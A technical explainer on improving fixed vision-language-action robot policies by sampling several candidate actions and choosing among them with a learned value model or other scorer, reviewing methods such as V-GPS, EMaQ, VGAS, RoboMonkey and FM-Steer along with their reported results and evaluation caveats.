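# Choosing among a fixed robot policy's sampled actions with a learned value model

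## What does it mean to re-rank the actions of a fixed robot policy?

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's next action based on what the robot currently senses. Many learned policies cover a single skill, such as picking up one kind of object. A generalist policy uses one model for many tasks, and its inputs are camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the mushroom in the pot". The usual design today is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which developers make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements.

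Re-ranking is a way to improve a robot's behaviour without changing its policy. Ordinarily, the control software samples one action from the policy and the robot carries it out. With re-ranking, the software samples several actions, a separate model scores them, and the robot carries out a high-scoring one. The sampled actions are called candidates, N is the number of candidates, and the policy they come from is the base policy.

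### What the policy takes in and puts out

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that is a convenient example because its weights and training code are public. The model takes a camera image and an instruction and returns seven numbers. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), three of them move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and the model outputs the bin as a token, much as a language model outputs a piece of a word. An action is therefore a short line of text, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives as a possible output of RT-2, an earlier VLA.

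These models learn by imitation. People demonstrate tasks on real robots, and the model learns to predict the demonstrator's actions from what the robot saw. OpenVLA learned to predict the next action token across 970,000 recorded episodes, which took 21,500 hours of computing on A100 chips. Models trained this way do roughly what their demonstrators tended to do, including their clumsy grasps.

Many newer models output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted together. The model in *π0* (2024) predicts 50 actions at a time using flow matching, which *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes for a VLA with 552 billion parameters. Training blends a demonstrated chunk with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a new chunk, the network starts from fresh noise and moves in the predicted direction in four small steps. Diffusion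 models are closely related and also start from noise, which they remove gradually.

Re-ranking requires a policy that can produce different actions from the same state, and both designs can. A token-based model assigns a probability to every bin, so the software can draw a bin at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. In a flow-based model, the starting noise fully determines the chunk when the observation, weights and numerical solver are held fixed, as *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes. The software can therefore get a new candidate by drawing new noise.

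### What a Q-value measures

Ranking the candidates needs some notion of a better and a worse action, and the standard one comes from reinforcement learning. The state is everything the decision depends on: for a VLA, the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. After each step the robot receives a reward, which might be 1 on completing the task and 0 otherwise. The return adds up the rewards to come, and shrinks later ones by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

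return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With γ = 0.98, a success 20 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.67 and one 50 steps away about 0.36, so faster successes have higher values.

The Q-function, or critic, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the robot takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on, as defined in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018). The true Q is unknown for a real robot, so a neural network estimates it, and those estimates are used to rank the candidate actions.

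The words "from then on" leave open which policy makes the later decisions. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer to estimate the probability that the task succeeds if the robot executes this candidate and the plain base policy makes every later decision. But in practice the robot re-ranks at every later step too. The score therefore describes a slightly different policy from the one the robot is running, and if re-ranking helps, the score is somewhat too low. This may matter little for the ranking, which depends only on the order of the candidates. One of the older methods described below removes the mismatch.

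### One control step

The robot observes the scene, and the software draws N candidate actions from the base policy for that observation. The scorer gives each a number, the robot executes one of the actions, and the process repeats with a new observation. *DiVeR* (2026) describes this arrangement as a stochastic proposer paired with a verifier, and nearly all the recent robot systems share it.

Hsieh and colleagues set N to only 2. The base policy, a VLA called π0.5, generates two chunks of ten actions from independently seeded noise. The scorer evaluates the first eight actions of each chunk, and the robot executes the higher-scoring eight unaltered before taking a new observation. This raised average success on three real manipulation tasks from 44.7% to 67.3%.

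They also ran a control in simulation. Choosing between the two candidates at random gave 77.5% success, compared with 78.8% for the base policy alone and 82.3% with the scorer. Random choice should match the base policy, up to noise, because a random pick from independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Any gain therefore has to come from the ranking, not from the extra candidates themselves.

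There are two common rules for turning scores into a choice. The argmax rule takes the candidate with the highest score, and best-of-N is the usual name for drawing N candidates and applying it. The softmax rule, which Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Your Generalists*, offer alongside it in their system V-GPS, draws a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores:

probability of candidate i = exp(Qᵢ/β) / [exp(Q₁/β) + … + exp(Q_N/β)]

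Here β is a temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply the odds favour the top score.

Suppose the instruction is to pick up a mug and the policy proposes four grasps. The scorer rates the handle at 0.70, the rim at 0.60, the body at 0.40, and a grasp that would miss the mug at 0.10. With β = 0.1, dividing the scores by β gives 7, 6, 4 and 1. Exponentiating these and dividing each result by the largest gives 1, 0.37, 0.05 and 0.002, which sum to about 1.42. The probability of choosing the handle grasp is 1/1.42, or about 70%.

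| Candidate grasp | Q-value | Argmax | Softmax, β = 0.1 | Softmax, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.70 | 100% | 70.4% | 31.3% |
| Rim | 0.60 | 0% | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| Body | 0.40 | 0% | 3.5% | 23.2% |
| Air beside the mug | 0.10 | 0% | 0.2% | 17.2% |
| Average Q-value of the choice | | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The softmax approaches the argmax as β shrinks toward zero, and a uniform random choice among the four actions as β grows. The uniform choice has an average score of 0.45 and is equivalent to sampling from the base policy. Whether a given β is large depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every Q-value by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a β that suits one critic is a poor guide to what will suit another.

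Accepting a lower average score can make sense because the scores are estimates. If the critic overrates the handle grasp, the robot picks the handle every time under the argmax rule, but under the softmax rule with β = 0.1 it still tries the rim a quarter of the time. Nakamoto and colleagues describe β as setting the balance between trust in the policy and trust in the critic, but in their real-robot trials they used greedy selection with N = 50 and found the results satisfactory.

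### Why select instead of fine-tuning?

An alternative to re-ranking is to train the policy further so that it chooses better actions on its own. This is sometimes impossible because the developer keeps the weights private and offers the policy only through an interface. Re-ranking can still work without the weights, as long as the interface allows users to sample several actions.

Avoiding the computation needed for fine-tuning is another reason to keep the policy fixed, but a weaker one than it looks. Nakamoto and colleagues point out that fine-tuning OpenVLA takes eight A100 chips, and the newest models are far larger. However, *OpenVLA* reports that low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, works on consumer graphics cards. *ScaleVLA* uses a 552-billion-parameter model but trains only its action head, the comparatively small part that outputs movements, and computes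 the features from the rest of the network once in advance.

Re-ranking seems to me very convenient in operation, as well as reversible. An engineer who distrusts the scorer can set N, the number of candidate actions, to 1 and get the original policy back. N can also change from one run to the next without retraining, a point that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *GEM*.

A policy is "fixed" only in the sense that its weights don't change once selection begins, and researchers often fine-tune it first. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations per simulated task before freezing it and adding the scorer. In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on five demonstrations per task. They observed that the policy then reached for the right object but often narrowly missed, so they used selection to pick out the accurate reaches.

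### What selection cannot do

Re-ranking can only choose among actions the policy proposes, so even a good critic can't help if none of them would work. Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on a simulated task, putting an eggplant in a basket. The base policy succeeded 49% of the time alone and 84% of the time when their critic chose among its candidates. When the same critic chose among random actions instead, the success rate was zero.

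The limit also applies to a competent policy, though it is harder to see. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured it for a policy that outputs a predicted image of the result along with each action. At each of 48 simulator states, they tried 16 candidate actions, resetting the simulator to that state before each one and letting the same policy finish the episode. Their percentages imply that all 16 candidates led to success at 32 of the states and all 16 led to failure at another 10. The choice could affect the outcome only at the remaining 6, where fewer than one in five candidates succeeded. A selector with perfect knowledge of the results would have reached 79.2% success, against 68.9% for picking at random.

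Ten points is not a general ceiling, because the sample covers only four tasks and the opening decisions of each episode, and it changes one decision at a time, whereas a real selector acts at every step. The same group also reran whole episodes up to 16 times from identical starting scenes, across 24 tasks. With more runs, the share of scenes with at least one success rose from 64.3% to 77.4%. On one task, moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, the share stayed at 63.3% regardless of the number of runs, so in the remaining scenes a scorer would have had no successful run to select.

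### Where the method came from

Re-ranking came to robotics from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns good behaviour from a fixed set of recordings, without further trial and error. Its purpose there was to limit the choice to proposed actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents on the same data, which one agent collected during training and the other only received. The second agent did much worse in every trial. They traced the failure to extrapolation error, in which a critic can assign unrealistically high values to actions absent from its data. An agent that maximises value then tends to choose those actions. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the data, samples n actions from it, adjusts each by a small bounded amount and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The method reduces to imitation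 when n = 1 and there is no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning, with the same extrapolation error, when both the number of samples and the size of the adjustment are unlimited.

Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, dropped the nudging, so that every executed action comes straight from the imitation model μ. They also built N into the critic's training. A critic learns by backup: it revises its estimate for one state using its own estimate for the next. Theirs assumes that the agent will draw N candidates in the next state s′ and take the best:

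Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[ max( Q(s′, a₁), …, Q(s′, a_N) ) ], with a₁, …, a_N drawn from μ

Suppose one action in s′ is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and μ proposes the good action with probability 0.2. The expected maximum over N samples is then 1 − 0.8^N, which is 0.20 for N = 1, 0.59 for N = 4 and 0.97 for N = 16. If μ never proposes the good action, the expected maximum is 0 for every N.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general version for problems with a finite set of states. With N = 1, the backup yields the value of μ. As N grows, it approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions μ might propose, and increasing N never makes the policy worse. For each N, the resulting Q-function is the value of the agent that picks the best of N actions at every step, which is how EMaQ avoids the mismatch in the scorer of Hsieh and colleagues. These results assume exact values.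 For learned critics, Ghasemipour and colleagues warned that a very large N raises the chance of drawing an unusual action with a mistaken score.

The method depends heavily on how well the imitation model captures the data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed why in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, using a toy car that earns the same reward for reaching either end of a track. A policy that can represent only one cluster of actions averages "left" and "right" and stays where it is. A diffusion model proposes both actions, and the critic chooses between them. Their method, selecting from behaviour candidates (SfBC), draws the final action with weights exp(αQ), which is the softmax rule with α = 1/β. They derived the rule by trading off a high Q-value against a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much the new behaviour differs from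 the old.

SfBC still used the imitation model while training the critic. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) trained the two separately and combined them only when choosing an action. It too could resample candidates by weight, but taking the one with the highest Q-value tended to work better. This separation makes it possible to attach a critic to a policy that somebody else trained, as V-GPS did with five off-the-shelf generalist policies. Xu and colleagues have since applied the EMaQ backup to action chunks, where the next decision comes h steps later and the discount becomes γ^h.

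In the offline work, the imitation model and the critic learned from the same recordings, so a faithful imitation model would propose only the kinds of actions the critic had trained on. That safeguard disappeared with the move to generalist robots. The V-GPS critic learned from two robot datasets, while Octo, one of the policies it steers, learned from 25, so Octo can propose actions that are common in its own training data but unfamiliar to the critic.

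## How is the Q-function trained, and how much does it help?

V-GPS is worth describing in detail because later systems reuse its reward labels and, in some cases, its loss function. Nakamoto and colleagues first observed how Octo failed on a real robot arm. It gripped a slippery plastic pepper where it slid out, released a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and held a piece of sushi so long that it fell outside the pot. Octo had the right object each time but got the exact grasp or the timing of the release wrong. Another action sampled from the same policy might well avoid such small errors, but this helps only if the value model scores that action higher.

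### From demonstrations to rewards

The critic learned from two public datasets. Bridge V2 contains 45,000 demonstrations on a WidowX tabletop arm, recorded in 24 environments at five steps per second. Fractal contains 130,000 episodes on the Google Robot, covering more than 700 tasks.

Neither dataset includes rewards, so Nakamoto and colleagues assigned them by assuming that every episode ends with the task complete. They gave the last three steps of each episode a reward of 1 and all earlier steps 0. Training worked better when they subtracted 1 from every reward, so that the last three steps earn 0 and all others earn −1.

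With these labels, the value of an action measures how much time is left. If k steps remain before the final three, then

Q = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1)) = −(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With the discount factor set to γ = 0.98, an action 20 steps before the final three has a value of about −16.6, and one 50 steps before them has a value of about −31.8. An action that never leads to success has a value of −50.

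This labelling takes little work, but the data includes no episodes labelled as failures, such as one that ends with the pepper on the floor. If a demonstrator fumbled a grasp and recovered, the critic can learn that fumbling takes extra time. But it has to learn which actions are bad largely from the fact that demonstrators didn't take them, and that signal comes from the loss function rather than the rewards.

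The network has 25.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest Octo model and less than half a percent of OpenVLA's 7 billion. An image encoder processes the camera picture, and the instruction adjusts every block of that encoder. Two layers of 256 units then take the encoder's output and the seven action numbers and produce a single score.

### The Cal-QL loss

Nakamoto and colleagues trained the critic with calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL. It minimises

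loss = α · { E[ max( Q(s, a_π), Q^μ(s, a_π) ) ] − E[ Q(s, a_D) ] } + ½ · E[ ( Q(s, a_D) − y )² ]

where a_D is an action from the recordings. The action a_π comes from an auxiliary policy π, the actor, which helps to train the critic and plays no part in selection afterwards.

The squared term at the end is ordinary Q-learning. Its target y is r + γ · Q̄(s′, a′), which is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the action the actor would take next. Q̄ is a delayed copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. This term passes information about the time remaining from the end of each recording back to earlier steps.

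The terms in braces are the conservative part. The first lowers the scores of the actor's actions, many of which no demonstrator took, and the second raises the scores of recorded actions. An unfamiliar action can therefore keep a high score only if the squared term counteracts this penalty, and α sets the penalty's weight. Nakamoto and colleagues used α = 5.

The maximum makes the method "calibrated" by using Q^μ, the value of a reference policy μ, as a floor. If the critic gives an unfamiliar grasp a score of −5 and the reference value is −20, the penalty pushes the score down until it passes −20. Below that point the maximum is −20 whatever the critic outputs, so the penalty stops lowering the score. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the older method that Cal-QL modifies, has no such floor and can push scores far below any return the robot could get.

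Nakamoto and colleagues chose a conservative critic for two reasons. First, re-ranking applies the critic only once and doesn't improve the policy over repeated rounds. They therefore wanted an estimate close to the value of the best behaviour the data supports, whereas simpler methods such as SARSA estimate the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour. Second, they planned to use one critic with several policies trained on other data, so it had to evaluate actions unlike those in its own training data.

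### How IQL differs

As an alternative, Nakamoto and colleagues trained a second critic with implicit Q-learning (IQL). It avoids asking about unrecorded actions during training. Alongside Q, it learns a value V(s) for the state alone, and the target becomes y = r + γ · V(s′). The loss for V uses only recorded actions:

loss = |τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², with u = Q(s, a_D) − V(s)

With τ = 0.7, the loss weights an error by 0.7 when V is too low and by 0.3 when V is too high, so V settles above the average value of the recorded actions. If the recorded actions in some state are worth 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the loss is lowest at V = 0.7 instead of 0.5. Raising τ toward 1 moves V toward the value of the best recorded action.

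IQL therefore never trains on its own mistaken scores for unfamiliar actions. But it has no term that lowers those scores, and at selection time its critic must score whatever actions the base policy proposes. This would explain why the IQL critic performed worse than the Cal-QL critic as N grew.

### Results on a real arm

The real-robot test used Octo-small-1.5 as the base policy, a 27-million-parameter model whose developers had added rephrased instructions to its training. The test covered six pick-and-place tasks in three scenes. Scene A used a tabletop from the training data with new combinations of objects, scene B used a familiar tabletop set an inch lower than usual, and scene C used a tabletop that was not in the training data. Each task had 20 trials with randomised object positions. Selection was greedy, taking the highest-valued of N = 50 sampled actions.

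| Task | Scene | Octo alone | With V-GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green pepper in pot | A | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Sweet potato on cloth | A | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mushroom on cloth | B | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Mushroom in pot | B | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Sushi in pot | C | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Spoon in pot | C | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Octo succeeded in 29 of 120 trials alone and in 53 of 120 with the critic. The paper's introduction reports this as an 82% improvement, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain is 20 percentage points. Given sampling error, the plausible range is roughly 8 to 32 points, so the overall gain is unlikely to be luck. The evidence for individual tasks is much weaker, and the sweet potato result, for example, depends on one extra success.

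The improvements match the failures that motivated the work. On the mushroom task, the critic scored actions higher if they kept the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth, and success doubled. On the sushi task, it gave higher scores to actions that let go in time. This is roughly what one would hope for when rewards measure time to completion, since releasing too early or too late delays the end of the episode.

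### Results in simulation

Nakamoto and colleagues then attached the same critic to five policies in SIMPLER, a simulator built to reproduce real-robot test setups. The policies were OpenVLA, three versions of Octo, and RT-1-X, a transformer policy with 35 million parameters. There were four tasks on the WidowX and two on the Google Robot. Each policy had 300 trials per task, except OpenVLA, which had 50 because it was slow to run.

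| Base policy | WidowX | Google Robot | All six tasks | All six, IQL critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Octo-base | 0.17 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 0.01 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.29 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 0.14 |
| RT-1-X | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.15 |
| OpenVLA | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.31 |

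All five averages rose, but across the 30 combinations of policy and task, the Cal-QL critic improved 20, left 5 unchanged and made 5 worse. Most of the drops were small. The largest was for Octo-small on placing a spoon on a towel, where success fell from 0.52 to 0.46. Octo-base also got worse on the Google Robot, where its success at picking up a can fell from 0.29 to 0.24.

Much of the improvement comes from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket. The robot has to lift a slippery object over a wall, and an imprecise policy hits the wall. Octo-small's rise from 0.49 to 0.84 came on this task, while its average on the other five tasks moved only from about 0.23 to 0.25. Without the eggplant task, the mean gain across all five policies falls from 5.6 points to 3.1. Nakamoto and colleagues regard the eggplant result as confirmation that the critic helps most with precise manipulation. That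 seems reasonable, but the averages then depend heavily on whether the benchmark includes such a task.

The simulation results also overstate the method's benefit somewhat. For each policy, Nakamoto and colleagues tried N = 10 and N = 50 with β = 0, 0.1 and 1, and reported the best of the six results. The base policy had no settings to vary. Even if choosing among actions had no effect, the best of six independent measurements would exceed the true success rate by about 1.3 standard errors on average. For OpenVLA, with 50 trials per task, this is about 2.4 points, compared with a reported gain of 3. For Octo-base, it is about one point, which is as large as the reported gain. The improvements for Octo-small and Octo-small-1.5 are much too big to explain this way.

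The two critics are hard to rank from these numbers. Cal-QL did better with two of the Octo models, and IQL did better with OpenVLA, mainly because it raised success on the eggplant task from 0.14 to 0.54 while Cal-QL reached only 0.20. With 50 trials, that difference is unlikely to be chance. It seems to conflict with the argument for conservatism, because OpenVLA learned from a much broader dataset than the critic did, so a conservative critic like Cal-QL should handle its proposals better.

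### What the controls rule out

In a control on the eggplant task, choosing at random among Octo-small's candidates gave a success rate of 0.49, the same as the base policy and consistent with the random-choice control of Hsieh and colleagues. The critic's failure with random actions, described earlier, showed that it also needs sensible proposals.

Cal-QL and IQL training also produce actors, so Nakamoto and colleagues could test whether the base policy was needed. Both actors scored 0.00 on the spoon and eggplant tasks, and they always kept the gripper open, both in simulation and on the real arm. Recorded gripper commands cluster around fully open and fully closed, but these actors output a single bell curve, which fits such data badly. The critic had still learned values that were useful for choosing among the actions of a policy with a more flexible output distribution, even though its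 own actor could not represent the right actions.

Nakamoto and colleagues also compared V-GPS with fine-tuning. When they trained Octo-small further on Bridge V2, its average on the four WidowX tasks fell from 0.30 to 0.22, whereas V-GPS reached 0.38. An Octo model trained on Bridge V2 from scratch reached 0.01, and a standard diffusion policy reached 0.12.

This result shows that selection beats one kind of fine-tuning, not fine-tuning in general. Octo had already learned from Bridge V2, so the extra training repeated old demonstrations. It was also imitation learning, which did not use the rewards. A fairer comparison would be with a policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on the same labels, or one fine-tuned on new demonstrations of the test tasks.

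On the eggplant task, the critic worked almost as well with much less training data. An IQL critic trained on all of Bridge V2 reached 0.59, as did one trained on half of it, and one trained on a tenth reached 0.55.

### A failure to reproduce the gain

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) used the published V-GPS critic as a baseline for its own scorer. On a real WidowX, over four tasks with ten trials each, OpenVLA succeeded 35% of the time alone and 30% with V-GPS. Adding V-GPS again lowered OpenVLA's success rate in SIMPLER, on the same four WidowX tasks that Nakamoto and colleagues had used.

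The two groups' tests differ in nearly every respect that might matter:

| | Nakamoto and colleagues | Kwok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot: base policy | Octo-small-1.5 | OpenVLA (openvla-7b) |
| Real robot: N and β | 50, greedy | 10, β = 1 |
| Real robot: trials | 6 tasks × 20 | 4 tasks × 10 |
| Real robot: success | 24% → 44% | 35% → 30% |
| Simulation: OpenVLA checkpoint | openvla-v01-7b | openvla-7b |
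| Simulation: N and β | Best of six settings per policy | Best of six settings per task |
| Simulation: OpenVLA alone, WidowX tasks | 5% | About 38% |

The real-robot result is only weak evidence that V-GPS does harm. The five-point gap comes from 14 successes against 12 out of 40 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The temperature may also have weakened the critic's influence. V-GPS scores run from −50 to 0, and near the end of a task each step of delay lowers the score by about one point. If ten candidates had scores spread evenly over one point, the softmax with β = 1 would choose the best of them only 16% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick, so the robot would behave much like plain OpenVLA. If the scores were spread over ten points, it would choose the best candidate 67% of the time. The size of the effect therefore depends on how widely the critic's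 scores for OpenVLA's proposals varied, but the softmax certainly favored the top-scoring action less strongly than the greedy rule used in the original trials.

The tasks were also harder for the critic. Kwok and colleagues chose tasks outside the training data. These included an instruction that is not in Bridge V2, distracting objects, and a hammer that appears in none of the dataset's demonstrations. Nakamoto and colleagues had warned that a critic trained on data from two robots would have limited ability with unseen objects and language.

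None of this explains the simulation result, because Kwok and colleagues used the same SIMPLER tasks and searched the same six settings. They also reported the best setting for each task separately, which should favour V-GPS more than the original procedure did. But their OpenVLA checkpoint was much stronger, succeeding about 38% of the time on tasks where the earlier experiment's checkpoint succeeded 5% of the time. A small critic may well be able to improve a policy that almost always fails but add little to a much better one.

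A test without a robot gives some support for this reading. Kwok and colleagues took 1,000 recorded states from Bridge V2, used the V-GPS critic to choose among OpenVLA's proposals, and measured how far each choice was from the demonstrator's action. The critic reduced the error by 6% compared with OpenVLA's single most likely action. So it carries information about OpenVLA's proposals, though perhaps too little to increase the number of completed tasks.

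On balance, the improvement to Octo on a real arm looks genuine. Kwok and colleagues did not test Octo with V-GPS, so their results don't contradict it. The broader claim that one critic improves any generalist policy is much more doubtful.

### Scoring whole action chunks

V-GPS rates one action at a time, but most newer policies output chunks of actions, so VGAS trains its critic on chunks. Its base policy is SmolVLA, a model with half a billion parameters, which Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on five demonstrations per task. They trained the critic on the same demonstrations and, as in V-GPS, counted the last three steps as success. They tested VGAS in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks. At each decision, the critic rated eight candidate chunks, usually of 32 actions each, and the robot executed the first 20 actions of the highest-rated one.

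| Method | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| SmolVLA alone | 39.8% |
| Critic with no penalty | 37.9% |
| Critic with CQL penalty | 42.2% |
| Transformer critic with CQL penalty | 41.8% |
| VGAS | 49.0% |
| VGAS without its geometric loss | 36.4% |
| VGAS without its Q-learning loss | 45.5% |

The second row shows that adding a critic can lower performance. With so few demonstrations, a critic with no penalty overrated some chunks that narrowly missed, and best-of-N picked them. The CQL penalty fixed this but gained little over the base policy. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to CQL lowering the scores of all the policy's proposals, good and bad, which leaves too little difference between them to rank. They support this with plots in which the CQL critic gives every candidate nearly the same low value.

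Their remedy uses the demonstration as a yardstick. Take a state from the data, the chunk A that the demonstrator executed there, and some other chunk Â. VGAS trains the critic toward

target for Â = y − c · ‖Â − A‖²

where y is the usual Q-learning target for the demonstrated chunk and c is a positive constant. A chunk loses value smoothly as it departs from the demonstration, and errors in position count five times as much as errors in rotation or in the gripper. A second term trains the difference between two chunks' scores to match the difference between their targets, since selection depends only on the ranking. The comparison chunks include the policy's own proposals, noisy and cut-off copies of the demonstration, and blends of a demonstration with a proposal.

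The last two rows of the table suggest that most of the critic's benefit comes from recognising chunks that resemble a demonstration, and less from estimating long-run reward. Success fell below that of the base policy without the geometric loss, but only to 45.5% without the separate Q-learning loss, which keeps more than half of the gain. These results don't fully separate the two effects, because the geometric target still contains y. Learning to recognise resemblance is sensible with five demonstrations, but it would penalise a good action that no demonstrator used.

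VGAS improved results on all four suites. The gain was largest on the suite that varies the objects, from 45.8% to 59.0%, and smallest on the suite of long tasks, from 15.5% to 20.0%. The gains shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from 5 to 30, because the base policy became more accurate. Xu and colleagues did not test the method on a real robot.

### Scoring half-finished actions

Flow policies such as π0 build an action chunk in steps from noise, so a critic can influence the chunk before it is complete. *Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic this way, and *FM-Steer* (2026) presents a closely related design as an add-on for existing flow policies.

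The policy generates several candidate action chunks and stops denoising each at a different point, so most still contain some noise. A critic rates them, and the system cuts the highest-rated one into shorter pieces. A second, much smaller network then finishes denoising these pieces using new camera images. According to the *FM-Steer* abstract, the slow selection and the fast refinement run asynchronously, so the robot does not have to wait for the critic before each movement.

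The critic closely follows V-GPS. Song and colleagues rewarded the last three steps of each demonstration and trained the critic with Cal-QL. To check it, they plotted the scores of many candidate actions and found that the demonstrated actions lay in high-value regions. This is weak evidence that the critic is good, because the Cal-QL loss directly raises the scores of demonstrated actions. The same pattern could appear even if the critic had learned nothing about which actions succeed.

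The success rates are more impressive. Song and colleagues reported gains over π0 of 4.4 percentage points on LIBERO, 25.9 on SIMPLER and 12.9 on real robots. The supplement to *FM-Steer* reports that the Google Robot's success rate in SIMPLER rose from 58.8% with π0 to 78.7% when the simulated scenes matched the real ones visually, and from 54.8% to 74.1% when the tests varied backgrounds, lighting and layout.

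| Google Robot task, visually matched scenes | π0 | FM-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 72.7% | 97.0% |
| Move one object near another | 65.3% | 80.4% |
| Open or close a drawer | 38.3% | 58.8% |
| Average | 58.8% | 78.7% |

These starting points are far higher than Octo's, but the numbers don't resolve the doubt that the OpenVLA result raised about strong policies, because the system adds both the critic and the second network to π0. The second network has its own training on demonstrations and receives newer images than π0 did when it proposed the chunk, so it could improve control even if the choice among candidates were random.

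A third-party summary of *FM-Steer* lists an experiment that separates the two. On LIBERO, the full system reached 98.6%. With a single candidate, and so no selection, it reached 93.8%, close to the 94.2% of π0 alone. By these figures, the critic would account for the whole gain. Random selection reached only 84.9%, worse than no selection. A random pick can be worse than the default here because some candidates are noisier than others, whereas the candidates in the random-choice controls above were independent samples from the same distribution. The summary's Google Robot figures disagree with the paper's supplement, so its other numbers may also be unreliable.

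A critic can also shape an action while the policy is generating it. *QPILOTS* (Ruan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a critic to steer the denoising of frozen flow policies toward higher values. It averaged 90% success across 50 tasks on a standard reinforcement-learning benchmark. With a large frozen VLA, it matched or beat earlier run-time steering methods on six simulated manipulation tasks. Such steering can reach actions that no finite set of samples would contain, so the robot is not limited to actions the base policy proposes.

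## What else can score the candidates, and what does selection cost?

Training a Q-function requires rewards, which V-GPS had to assign by assuming that every demonstration ended in success. Other scorers are trained on different signals, and a high score means something different for each.

| Type of scorer | What it learns from | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | Rewards assigned to recorded episodes | High expected future return |
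| Distance-trained preference model | Pairs of proposals, one nearer the demonstrated action | Likeness to the demonstrator's action |
| Contrastive model | Demonstrated actions matched with their instructions and images | Good fit between action and instruction |
| The policy's own confidence | Nothing beyond the policy's training | A prediction that depends strongly on the inputs |
| Success classifier | The policy's own successes and failures | Likeness to actions from successful attempts |

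### Likeness to a demonstration

The scorer in RoboMonkey learns from comparisons between actions. Kwok and colleagues took recorded states from Bridge V2, sampled several actions from OpenVLA at each one, used clustering to keep a varied handful, and formed every possible pair. The winner of each pair is the action closer to the demonstrator's, measured by root-mean-square error (RMSE) across the numbers that make up each action. This produced 20 million comparisons without human labelling.

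The scorer itself is LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model, with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number R. Training minimises

loss = −log σ( R(winner) − R(loser) − α · (Δ* − Δ̂)² ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Without the last term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise preferences into scores. Its loss is 0.13 when the winner scores 2 points above the loser and 2.13 when the winner scores 2 points below. The last term compares Δ*, the gap between the two actions' errors, with Δ̂, the gap between their scores, so that actions with similar errors get similar scores. With α = 0.1, this term raised the F1 score for picking winners slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85.

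Kwok and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the RMSE directly. It did about as well as the preference model on familiar scenes, but the preference model's choices had 6% lower error on unfamiliar scenes and instructions.

Under these labels, no candidate can score higher than the demonstrated action. Suppose the demonstrator carried a mushroom around a bowl, and one candidate would carry it safely over the top and finish ten steps sooner. An accurate Q-function with time-based rewards would score the shortcut higher, but the distance label ranks it below any candidate that follows the detour. The label also penalizes a 5 mm error in open space as much as one at the moment of grasping, though only the second is likely to matter.

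The model may average out individual slips across many demonstrations, and so rank a typical action above a clumsy recorded one. But it cannot learn from the labels that a different strategy works better than the one the demonstrators used. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) likewise describes its own verifier, modelled on RoboMonkey's, as measuring closeness to the recorded actions of successful episodes.

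Scoring candidates by their likeness to the demonstrations can still be useful, because the base policy imitates them imperfectly. A single sample may differ from what demonstrators usually did, and the scorer can pick one that differs less.

### Candidates from a fitted Gaussian

Sampling OpenVLA repeatedly is slow, so RoboMonkey samples only a few actions from it and uses them to generate the candidates. In the real-robot trials, it sampled five actions, fitted a Gaussian to their movement and rotation values, and drew 16 candidates from that Gaussian. All 16 shared the same gripper command, which was chosen by majority vote among the five samples.

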